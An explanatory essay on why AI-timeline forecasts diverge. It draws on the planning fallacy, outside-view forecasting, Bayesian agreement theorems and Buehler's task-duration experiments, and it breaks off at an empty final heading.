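# Why Forecasters Disagree About AI Timelines, and How the Planning Fallacy Distorts Estimates of Time

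## What a timeline forecast is, and two ways to make one

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, and forecasters choose different levels. Many give dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Others prefer a narrower milestone, such as an AI that could replace a company's programmers.

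Forecasters' dates differ widely. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for an automated coder. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That same spring, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100.

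Different definitions explain some of this gap, but not all of it. The institute's bar for AGI is an AI that outdoes the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could have its automated coder years before that. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Whether reasonable people can reach different conclusions from the same data is a question for the theory of disagreement.

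### A distribution, with a year as its summary

Nobody knows when a milestone will arrive, so a full forecast is a probability distribution, which gives the chance that the milestone will have arrived by each year. The single year people quote is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, could share a median and still disagree about most of the other probabilities.

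| Probability of arrival by the end of | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 15% | 50% | 90% | 99% | over 99% |
| Ben | 15% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 88% |

Ana and Ben would both answer 2040 if asked for a single year, but their forecasts differ in the tails, the early and late ends of the distribution. Ben thinks arrival by 2030 is more than seven times as likely as Ana does, and he also puts 35% on dates after 2050, while she puts 10%. A government deciding whether to prepare before 2030 has much more reason to act if Ben is right than if Ana is.

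Ben's row ends with an 88% chance of arrival by 2100. The other 12% covers later arrival and no arrival ever. If we assume the milestone comes this century, his median is the year when his original probability reaches 44%, half of 88%, which is a year or two before 2040. This conditional median is earlier than his unconditional one, and the experts' median of 2050 is also conditional.

Real forecasters show the same differences. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), started from a model that gave 70% for an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He found this too confident, partly because of unknown unknowns, and cut the figures to 60% and 80%. That roughly doubled the probability he left for dates after January 2035. (All of these figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically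 feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.)

People can also misjudge how a forecast has changed if they confuse one summary of a distribution with another. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complains that several newspapers measured its change of mind by comparing an old mode, the single most likely date, with a new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the median is later than the mode, so this comparison can show a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

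Survey respondents rarely draw a whole curve. In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a large survey of AI researchers, each respondent gave three points for a milestone, each pairing a year with a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous distribution to each person's three points and combine the results. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. Three points determine the middle of a curve fairly well, but the tails of the published curve depend largely on the shape the analyst chose.

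### Calibration, and what to do without it

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen. For example, about 70% of the things that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance happen. Most people are poorly calibrated. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), Kahneman and Tversky reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time.

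Weather forecasters were an exception. The next day's temperature fell outside their predicted ranges about as often as it should have. Kahneman and Tversky credited repetition and feedback, because a meteorologist sees similar patterns of indicators many times and learns the outcome a day later.

A forecaster of AGI cannot learn this way, because the event happens at most once. Suppose the milestone in the table arrives in 2032. Ben had given it roughly a one in five chance of arriving by then, and Ana about one in fourteen. The outcome favours Ben's forecast a little, but events with a one in fourteen chance do happen, so a single outcome cannot show whether Ana forecast poorly or was unlucky. It also comes too late to help anyone who had to choose between the two forecasts beforehand.

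Forecasters are usually judged instead on their record with short-term questions. Superforecasters, generalists chosen for their measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have a good one. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy on unprecedented events, and *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raises the same doubt about every group of forecasters it covers. These warnings rest more on missing evidence than on any finding that the skill fails to carry over, but they still mean that a good record elsewhere cannot settle who is right about 2040.

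Forecasters get so little feedback that their priors matter a great deal. A prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before considering a given piece of evidence. Suppose two people see a new AI system finish a week's programming unaided, and they agree that this result is three times as likely if AGI is coming by 2035 as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by three moves a person who began at 10% to 25%, and a person who began at 50% to 75%. They interpreted the evidence identically, but the gap between them grew from 40 percentage points to 50.

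### The planning fallacy

A forecaster also has to choose which facts to base the forecast on. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is evidence about how similar cases turned out. In a sales forecast for a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. (Distributional information is a kind of data, whereas a prior is whatever a person believed before seeing the next piece of evidence.) Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable.

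Planning was one of Kahneman and Tversky's main examples. Scientists and writers underestimate how long a project will take even after years of missing their own schedules, and engineers had done the same with repairs to power stations. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but they noted that the error often persists even when planners are penalized for guessing low. The psychologist Roger Buehler, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, stresses the odd part of the definition, which is that people underestimate the time for the next task despite knowing that similar tasks took much longer. Their memories of those past tasks can be quite realistic.

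The proposed mechanism is partly arithmetic. A building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project has twenty possible mishaps, each independent and with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People don't intuitively combine small risks like this. Planners who know they tend to run late may add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky expected them to add too little, because they stay anchored to their first estimate.

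Their remedy was to ask how long similar projects usually take, rather than what might go wrong this time. They called these the external and internal approaches. The usual names now are the outside view, a forecast based on how a group of similar past cases turned out, and the inside view, one based on the particulars of the case. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, blamed overly optimistic forecasts on the inside view, which ties a prediction to plans and scenarios.

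The standard example comes from Kahneman's own work. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he then had everyone privately write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

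Kahneman next asked Seymour Fox, a team member and an expert in curriculum development, about other teams that had started from scratch. Fox could think of quite a few, and about 40% of them had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten more years from a comparable stage. Fox rated this team slightly below average. His own written estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, because he hadn't connected what he knew of other teams with his forecast for this one until Kahneman asked.

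The team carried on and took another eight years to finish the book, which was four times its central estimate. By then the ministry's enthusiasm had faded, and nobody used the textbook. The LessWrong post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 account. The figures there are the same, except that a 40% failure rate is rounded up to "an even chance of failure".

The story is weak evidence. Fox was recalling cases from memory, and Kahneman himself calls the close match between the outside figures and the outcome "surely a fluke". He defends a more modest claim, that an outside view based on well-chosen cases gets a forecaster into the right range and can show that the inside estimate is far outside it.

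### Choosing the comparison, and combining the two views

Choosing the group of past cases, called the reference class, is difficult because there is nearly always more than one candidate. For a new book, Kahneman and Tversky considered other books by the same author, books on the same topic, and books of the same general type. A broad class gives good statistics about cases that may not resemble the one at hand, while a narrow class has more similar cases but few of them, and may not include the outcome that will occur.

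They did not want forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the expert's intuitive estimate, but only as far as the expert's powers of prediction justify:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. Where no records exist, the expert can guess how often he would correctly pick the higher of two cases. If that share is p, then 2p − 1 roughly approximates ρ. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and he would rank pairs correctly 80% of the time. Then ρ is about 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies.

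Under standard statistical assumptions, a companion formula sets the uncertainty range for a single case at √(1 − ρ²) times the width of the range for its class. When ρ is 0.4, the factor is 0.92, so a moderately informative inside view narrows the range by only 8%. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet evaluated these procedures systematically.

The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* notes that people now use "inside view" and "outside view" in several related senses, and that in 2021 Kokotajlo proposed replacing the terms with less ambiguous ones. In the original sense, taking an outside view requires naming a reference class.

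### One's own project and a field's milestone

The people in the curriculum story were predicting their own work. They had a plan and could count chapters, and comparable teams existed. An AI timeline is instead a prediction of when an entire field, made up of rival groups that the forecaster mostly does not control, will first reach some point.

Kahneman and Tversky drew this distinction from the start. They listed the date by which researchers would find an effective cure for leukaemia among their examples of "essentially unique" prediction problems. In such cases, they wrote, little or no relevant distributional information exists, and the expert has to rely on singular information. They did not include the leukaemia date among their examples of the planning fallacy.

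A building is late if any one of many things goes wrong, but a field reaches a milestone as soon as any one of its groups succeeds. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of reaching it by some date, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and a person who studies each group's obstacles in turn may well guess too low. Real groups are not independent, since they share methods, chips and blind spots, and a milestone such as AGI may require many separate advances, any of which could cause a delay. So it is unclear whether forecasts for a field will tend to be too early or too late, while estimates for a single plan tend to be too early.

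Some forecasters are also trying to build the technology they forecast. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Anthropic, another AI developer, predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written by someone outside Anthropic, gave that about a 6% chance.

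Most recent AI forecasts have erred on the late side, whereas the planning fallacy would make them err on the early side if it applied to fields exactly as it does to projects. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups, himself included, against 18 months of progress. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The forecasts that were too optimistic came mostly from the heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly too optimistic, since what these leaders promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

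The company heads were also the ones in Todd's comparison predicting their own projects, so one would expect the planning fallacy to make their dates too early. But they have other reasons to name early dates. They need to raise money, and Hassabis has acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. Comparing groups, as Todd does, doesn't show whether an early date is a sincere mistake or a deliberate exaggeration.

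## What theory says about disagreement on shared evidence

Bias and exaggeration explain some of the spread in AI timelines, but sincere forecasters with excellent records could still disagree. One reason is that being well calibrated is easier than it sounds.

### Two calibrated forecasters who disagree

Suppose Ana and Ben, the hypothetical forecasters who shared a median, each give probabilities for 100 short-term AI milestones, and 40 of the milestones then happen. Ana gives every milestone 40%. Ben gives 50 of them 70% each and the other 50 10% each. Of the milestones Ben put at 70%, 35 happen, and of those he put at 10%, 5 happen. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, yet they disagree by 30 percentage points on every milestone.

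The Brier score distinguishes between them. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone happens, 0 if it doesn't), so a lower score is better.

Ana: 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24

Ben, likelier group: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Ben, other group: 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

Ben's average is 0.15, which is 0.09 better than Ana's. That gap is the square of 0.3, the distance between each of his forecasts and the overall rate of 40%. Calibration doesn't measure this advantage, because someone who knows only the overall rate can also be perfectly calibrated. So if two equally well-calibrated people disagree, one may know more than the other. Their scores on a long list of resolved questions would show which one, but no such list exists for AGI.

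Ana doesn't have to wait for the scores, though. If she knows that Ben is calibrated and that he sorts milestones by something she can't see, she should adopt his 70% or 10% as soon as she hears it, which ends the disagreement even if Ben never explains his reasoning.

### Aumann's theorem

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved a similar but much more general result in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal.

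The theorem has three premises. A common prior means that the two people would give the same probability to everything if they had the same information. Bayesian updating means that each of them reached their current probability by conditioning that prior on their own evidence. Common knowledge means that Ana knows Ben's probability, Ben knows that she knows it, she knows that he knows that she knows it, and so on without end, and likewise for Ana's probability. They don't need to have seen the same evidence or to know what kind of evidence the other has.

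The proof starts with a list of every way the world might be. Ana's evidence rules out some of these worlds and leaves a group that she cannot tell apart. Different evidence would leave her with a different group, so her possible evidence divides the list into separate groups. Ben's possible evidence divides the same list differently.

Let C be the set of worlds that fit everything that is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Ana is sure of whatever is common knowledge, so each of her groups lies either entirely inside C or entirely outside it. Suppose her probability for the event is 20%. Because that number is common knowledge, it must be 20% in every one of her groups inside C, and therefore 20% in C as a whole. If Ben's probability is 60%, the same reasoning with his groups gives the event a 60% chance in C. But the two share one prior, so the event can have only one probability in C,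 and Ana and Ben cannot be at 20% and 60%.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

Aumann's theorem describes people whose estimates are already common knowledge. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed how two people with a common prior can make their estimates common knowledge. They take turns announcing their probabilities, and each revises after hearing the other. If the number of possible pieces of evidence is finite, they always end with the same probability.

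The conversation can seem to make no progress for a long time at first. Suppose there are nine equally likely worlds, and a milestone arrives early only in worlds 3 and 4. Ana can tell from her evidence whether the true world is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben can tell from his whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. Each knows which groups of worlds the other can tell apart, and the true world is 1.

Ana and Ben are each estimating the probability that the true world, one of nine equally likely worlds, is 3 or 4. Ana knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces one in three. Ben can rule out 7, 8 and 9 from her announcement, but he already knew the world was between 1 and 4, so he announces one in two. Ana can then rule out 5 and 6, which she had also already done, so she repeats one in three. If her evidence had been 4–6, only world 4 would have been left and she would have announced certainty. Ben can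 therefore rule out world 4, and he moves to one in three. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case, for any number of steps, in which both people repeat the same conflicting numbers until the last step.

Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the two have used everything they know. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, Ana sees one and Ben sees the other, and each estimates the chance that the coins match. Both will say 50%, and neither will change that estimate after hearing the other's, although together they know the answer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. Still, an agreed estimate can be wrong, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists the question of when it is approximately correct as open.

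The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) that two honest, rational people need to exchange only on the order of 1/ε² bits to bring their estimates within ε of each other with high probability, however much each of them knows. He had expected to find that such people can disagree because agreement would take absurdly long. According to *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004), after exchanging about a thousand bits, or roughly 125 characters of plain text, two such people have less than a 10% chance of still being more than 10 percentage points apart.

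In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob gives a 5% chance to useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, perhaps a little higher or lower depending on what else he knows. Real conversations don't go this way, and one might guess that Bob would go up only to 10% or 15% out of respect for her judgement. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved more generally that two people with common priors cannot publicly predict in which direction the other will differ from them next.

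### Which premise fails for AI timelines

AI forecasters fail Hanson's test. After Daniel Kokotajlo and an expert who gives 2050 for AGI read each other's forecasts and reasons, Kokotajlo can still predict that the expert's next forecast will be later than his, and the expert can predict that Kokotajlo's will be earlier. Different definitions explain part of this, but even colleagues discussing the same milestone can usually predict which of them will name the earlier date. At least one premise of Aumann's theorem must therefore be false for these forecasters.

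Cowen and Hanson reviewed a series of later results that replace common knowledge, which nobody strictly has because it requires infinitely many layers of knowledge about another person, with a much weaker premise. The two people need only be confident that they know each other's estimates. If they assign a small chance to misunderstanding or dishonesty, the remaining difference between their estimates must also be small, so a gap of decades would require large doubts. Such doubts are reasonable about a company head who is raising money, but much less so about an independent forecaster who publishes a model and explains it line by line.

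No one updates exactly as Bayes's rule requires, but the agreement theorem still holds for people who make mistakes and know that they do. Cowen and Hanson compare such a person to a company with many irrational employees and a sensible chief executive, who treats their reports as data and corrects for their biases. She will often correct wrongly, but in her official statements she still shouldn't knowingly disagree with the chief executive of another company run the same way. A forecaster who knows about the planning fallacy could treat his own first guess like a report from one of those employees. Whether people manage to do this is an empirical question, and the curriculum team in Kahneman's story did not.

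Limits on human computation are harder to dismiss as a reason for disagreement. Aaronson showed that people with limited computing power can imitate the ideal conversation, and that the computation required doesn't grow with the amount they know. But it grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, where ε is the allowed gap between their final estimates, and he calls the procedure impractical.

The common prior is the one premise the theorem can't do without. Two Bayesians with different priors can share all their evidence, know each other's probabilities exactly, and still disagree. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, single out identical priors as the most doubtful assumption when people apply the theorem to practical disputes. AI forecasters plausibly start with different priors. One may begin with the long history of technologies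 that took decades to spread, and another with the steady growth of computing power. Disputes over the right reference class are partly disputes about priors.

The case that different priors cause the disagreement rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Long structured debates between AI forecasters have changed their views little, whereas if private information were the cause, the debates would have revealed it and narrowed the gap. However, stubbornness would also explain why their views changed so little.

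### Are disagreements honest?

Even if different priors explain the disagreement, they may not justify it. Cowen and Hanson argue that most people have a prior belief that they reason better than others. Together with accidents that affect opinions, such as a person's mood or how they first heard about a topic, this belief produces endless disagreements. Yet the same people criticise it in others. They object when a manager trusts his own engineering judgement over that of better-qualified staff, or when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson call a disagreement dishonest if it mainly comes from people breaking the standards of rationality they apply to everyone else. They think most disagreements are dishonest in this sense, usually because people deceive themselves rather than lie.

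Cowen and Hanson support this with a rough calculation. Suppose one person in ten thousand were an honest truth-seeker without a self-favouring prior, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations. About a thousand pairs of such truth-seekers should by now have met, recognised each other and stopped disagreeing about anything that involves their relative ability. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pair, apart from some cult-like or fan-like relationships.

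Their argument depends on what they call stylised facts about how people argue, and they concede that some of these may be wrong. It also explains disagreement in general better than it explains any one dispute. A self-favouring prior would make each AI forecaster too slow to move towards the others, but that wouldn't explain why one started at 2028 and another at 2050.

Aaronson accepts the same mathematics but thinks the common prior was never a reasonable idealisation. He argues that Sunday school lessons partly set a five-year-old's prior, rather than updating a prior the child already holds over all possible religions. In his view, people's different priors are a large part of what makes them different people. Hanson replies that priors have causes, and that if Ana could as easily have ended up with Ben's prior, she needs some reason to prefer her own. Aaronson answers that working out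 what one would believe with someone else's prior is very different from adopting it. He doesn't claim that every prior is rational, though, and neither he nor Hanson offers a way to check whether a given forecaster's prior is.

### When the same evidence leaves the gap open

A single piece of shared evidence often won't bring people with different priors closer together. For example, the two people from earlier who began at 50% and 10% and ended further apart could be judging whether AI progress will be fast.

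Evidence that two people interpret in the same way multiplies their odds by the same factor, so the ratio between their odds stays constant. If one person starts at odds of 1 to 1 and the other at 1 to 9, the first person's odds are nine times the second's. A result three times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress triples both, to 3 to 1 and 1 to 3, and the ratio is still nine. The result also moves both people equally far in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, so they stay about 2.2 apart on that scale. The gap in percentage points changes because a given step in log odds covers more points near 50% than near 0% or 100%.

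Suppose further results of the same strength arrive, each independent of the others once we know whether progress is fast.

| Results seen | Began at 50% | Began at 10% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 40 |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 40 |
| 3 | 96% | 75% | 21 |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 96.4% | 3 |

After five results, the two people's probabilities are nearly equal, although the gap between their log-odds is the same in every row. But the table depends on a series of independent results whose meaning both people accept.

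Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, study what happens without that acceptance. In their example, two polling experts forecast an election with two candidates from each of two parties. One gives the first party a 42% chance of winning and the other gives it 58%. Then both learn who won the primaries, and each revises the forecast without making a mistake. The first expert thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate, and drops to 33%. The second thinks it has nominated the strongest candidate in the race, and rises to 67%.

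Nielsen and Stewart prove that two people move apart in opposite directions like this exactly when the more doubtful one thinks the evidence is more likely if the event won't happen, and the more confident one thinks it is more likely if the event will. AI news could easily divide forecasters this way. If companies sharply increase their spending on chips, one forecaster may take that as a sign that rapid progress will continue, and another as a sign that each further step has become so expensive that progress will soon slow. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, observe that people often draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and that the disagreement persists even when it is common knowledge.

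### Merging of opinions, and the shortage of data

In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that, under a certain condition, people with different priors who watch the same endless stream of data will eventually agree about the whole future of the stream. Aumann's theorem instead concerns people who share a prior but have different evidence.

The condition is absolute continuity. If Ben gives a positive probability to everything Ana thinks possible, then Ana should be certain that their opinions will merge. For Ben to be certain too, Ana must give a positive probability to everything he thinks possible. Nielsen and Stewart doubt that rationality requires people to meet this condition. In problems with infinitely many outcomes, everyone has to give some possibilities zero probability, and people need not choose the same ones. The condition can fail even for two people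 whose probabilities are very close, if one gives an event zero and the other gives it one in a million. When it does hold, it implies only that each person is certain, according to their own prior, that their opinions will merge.

For AI timelines, the main obstacle to agreement is probably a lack of data, not a failure of this condition. Someone who gives zero probability to AGI ever arriving through present methods could never come to agree with someone who thinks it possible, but few forecasters who publish distributions rule it out entirely.

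QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture from an online economics course, gives a sense of how much data merging takes. A sceptic and an optimist watch the same biased coin. Before the first flip the sceptic gives heads an 11% chance and the optimist gives it 89%. The formulas in the lecture imply that they are still 37 points apart on the next flip after 10 flips, about 6 points after 100, and about 1 point after 600. On the whole future sequence they merge more slowly. The measure there is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event in that future, and it falls from 0.99 at the start to 0.23 after 600 flips. (Strictly, the lecture notes, merging for a coin with one fixed bias follows from a different theorem, but the numbers still show how slow it can be.)

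Forecasters of AGI have nothing like 600 flips to learn from, and they learn very little by waiting. In the earlier table, Ana gave a 98% chance that 2030 would end without AGI, and Ben gave 85%. If it does, an onlooker who began with even odds on whose distribution was better should favour Ana's by only 54% to 46%. If 2035 also passes without AGI, the probability that Ana's is better rises to 55%.

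Other data arrive every month, such as benchmark scores and measurements of how long a task an AI can complete. These data help if forecasters agree on what they imply about AGI, but forecasters often disagree about that. Ana and Ben could predict next year's benchmark scores equally well and still differ on how high the scores must go before an AI can do a whole job. Blackwell and Dubins's result also covers that question, but only as the data grow without limit, and by then Ana and Ben would have seen whether the milestone arrived.

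### What to do about an equally informed peer

A forecaster who can't wait for the data still has to decide how to respond to people who disagree. Philosophers have debated this question for disagreements between peers, meaning people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Adam Elga and David Christensen hold that people should move a long way towards a peer's view, and Elga would give the two views equal weight. Thomas Kelly holds that what people should believe still depends on what the original evidence supports, so someone who has judged it correctly may largely keep their view.

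The usual example in favor of moving toward a peer's view is a restaurant bill. Two friends who have been equally good at dividing bills in their heads get different answers, and neither should remain confident in their own. Nielsen and Stewart quote Christensen's reason, that a peer's disagreement is evidence that one has misinterpreted the original evidence. Christensen's *Disagreement and Public Controversy* (2014) begins with John Stuart Mill's remark that everyone knows himself to be fallible but few think it necessary to take precautions.

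Kelly's best objection is that giving both opinions equal weight can make the original evidence almost irrelevant. Suppose the evidence supports Ana's 2% for arrival by 2030, and Ben reached 15% by misreading it. If both move to the midpoint, 8.5%, Ana ends up as wrong as Ben even though she read the evidence correctly, which seems odd.

The problem with Kelly's view is that Ben also thinks he has read the evidence correctly. If both keep their views, so does the one who made the mistake, and neither has any way to tell who that is. Elga adds that if Ana could trust her own reading in every dispute, she could count the disputes, find that by her own reading she was usually right, and conclude that she is the better judge. She would conclude this without checking a single outcome, which seems absurd.

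Nielsen and Stewart point out that if two people can rationally disagree on the same evidence, their disagreement doesn't show that either has made a mistake. Two different totals for the restaurant bill prove an error because the bill has one right answer that anyone can calculate, but a 2% and a 15% chance of AGI by 2030 might each follow correctly from a different prior. Ana would then need another reason to change her estimate, such as Hanson's doubt that she has good reason to trust the prior she happened to get.

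It is also hard to tell who counts as a peer. Elga allows that his rule has less force in disputes over many connected questions, because each side may have independent reasons to think the other less reliable. This is often true of AI timelines, since people who disagree about the date of AGI also tend to disagree about what benchmarks measure and how fast companies will adopt new tools. Each can therefore regard the other as mistaken about much more than the date.

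## Experiments on predicting how long a task will take

Anyone who knows that people tend to finish late could allow for it when predicting how long a task will take. Psychologists have tested whether people do this, mostly with students who had work to hand in. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports the five studies that later researchers have built on.

### Students predicting their own work

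In the first study, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis predicted when they would submit it. Four still hadn't finished two semesters later. The other 33 predicted an average of 33.9 days and took 55.5. Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted, and about half finished even later than they had predicted they would if everything went as badly as possible.

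Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. A supervisor who knew the usual overrun could have removed the average error by multiplying every prediction by about 1.6.

Next, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name two tasks they meant to finish within a week, one for university and one for home, such as mending a bicycle. On average, the students predicted 5.8 days for the university task and took 10.7, and predicted 5.0 days for the home task and took 9.2. Their average confidence that they would meet their predicted date was 74% for the university task and 70% for the home task, but they met only 37% and 43% of these dates. Half of the students knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, and their predictions were just as optimistic as the others', so a wish to impress the researchers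 probably doesn't explain the error.

Deadlines had a large effect on when people finished. Of the university tasks, 62 had deadlines, which were 12.9 days away on average. Students predicted they would finish these tasks in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Their finishing times followed the deadlines closely (a correlation of 0.82), but their predictions hardly did (0.23). In the third study, students wrote down the deadline before they predicted. Their predictions then followed it closely, and they overran by much less, taking 7.1 days when they had predicted 6.0.

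The right correction factor ranges from about 1.2 in the third study to 1.8 in the second, so someone who learned it on one kind of task could be badly wrong on another. It is even less clear what factor would suit an AI milestone, which has no deadline.

### What people think about while predicting

The 78 students in the third study said their thoughts aloud as they made their predictions. About 71% of these thoughts were plans for getting the work done, such as starting on Tuesday and finishing the rest on Wednesday. Only 3% were about things that might go wrong. Another 7% were about the student's own past, mostly times when the work had gone to plan.

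This is what Kahneman and Tversky's explanation implies, since the students were imagining how the task would unfold and ignoring how similar tasks had gone. But the study doesn't show that thinking about the past would have helped. Students who mentioned past tasks were not significantly more likely to finish on time, and there were too few of them for a good test.

Students also found reasons to dismiss their past delays. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames a weekend's unfinished work on a visit from the in-laws. If the in-laws are away this weekend, the academic sees no reason to expect the same delay. To test this, the researchers asked students to explain one occasion when they had finished late and one when a friend had. On seven-point scales, raters judged the students' reasons for their own lateness to be more temporary than their reasons for the friend's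 (4.7 against 3.8) and more specific to the task (4.2 against 3.6).

The students chose which occasions to explain, so they may have picked delays that really were unusual. The fourth study avoided this problem by having everyone explain how the same assignment had gone. Those who finished later than they had predicted again gave more temporary and more specific reasons than those who finished on time. This isn't conclusive either, because people with more settled lives may finish on time more often and be right to give lasting reasons for it.

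### Connecting past experience to the present task

The fourth study also tested a remedy. The 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group predicted a finishing date without any prompt. Another group first described how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group did the same, then worked out when they would finish this tutorial if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible account, based on their past experience, of how that could happen.

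| | No prompt | Recalled past tasks | Connected them to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 days | 5.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Actual time | 6.8 days | 6.3 days | 7.0 days |
| Finished by own date | 29% | 38% | 60% |
| Average miss, early or late | 1.8 days | 2.0 days | 1.9 days |

Recalling past tasks did not lead the students to predict later finish dates, although they had just reported that they usually finished about a day before the deadline. Connecting those tasks to the tutorial moved the predicted dates about a day and a half later and removed the bias, but the predictions were no closer to the actual dates (bottom row).

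This is possible because bias and accuracy are different. Suppose four students each predict a date, three finish on that date, and the fourth finishes eight days late. They are two days late on average, and their average error is also two days. Adding two days to every prediction removes the bias, but now three predictions are off by two days and the fourth by six, so the average error grows to three days. The thesis students' errors followed roughly this pattern, since many finished near their predicted date and a few finished very late.

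The figures in the table show the same trade. If we count an early finisher as zero days late and a late finisher as zero days early, the students without a prompt averaged about 1.55 days late and 0.25 days early. Those who connected past and present averaged about 1.0 days late and 0.9 days early, so their lateness was about half a day lower and their earliness was higher by slightly more than that. This trade helps someone who is penalized for finishing late, but not someone who simply wants to know the date. Someone forecasting AI timelines who adds five years to every estimate as a precaution faces the same choice.

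Buehler and colleagues note that the successful prompt combined a record of the past with an account of a slower route to finishing, so they couldn't tell which one mattered more. Earlier assignments were also a misleading reference class for the tutorial. The students finished it about four days before its deadline on average, so they would have been much too pessimistic if they had assumed their usual one day.

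### Predicting someone else's work

In the fifth study, 123 new students predicted when one of the students from the unprompted group would finish the tutorial. These observers saw the student's deadline and own prediction. Some also saw the student's plans, some saw the student's record with past assignments, and some saw both.

The observers predicted 8.5 days on average. The people doing the work had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, so the observers overestimated by 1.7 days and the people doing the work underestimated by 1.3. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the person's past when they listed their thoughts, compared with 2% of the people doing the work. But observers who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0 days, and most of them thought of problems that might come up, so the observers' caution didn't come only from considering the person's past.

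This resembles Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, in which company heads predicted slightly too much progress from their own projects and outsiders predicted too little. The analogy is loose, since the observers were judging one student's hour of work. Buehler and colleagues also don't expect observers to be too cautious in general. They think observers rely more on how past tasks went, and so will predict too early a finish when a task goes worse than those did. By the same reasoning, outsiders who judged AI by its past pace would forecast too late if progress sped up and too early if it slowed down.

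### Neglect, faulty memory and wishful thinking

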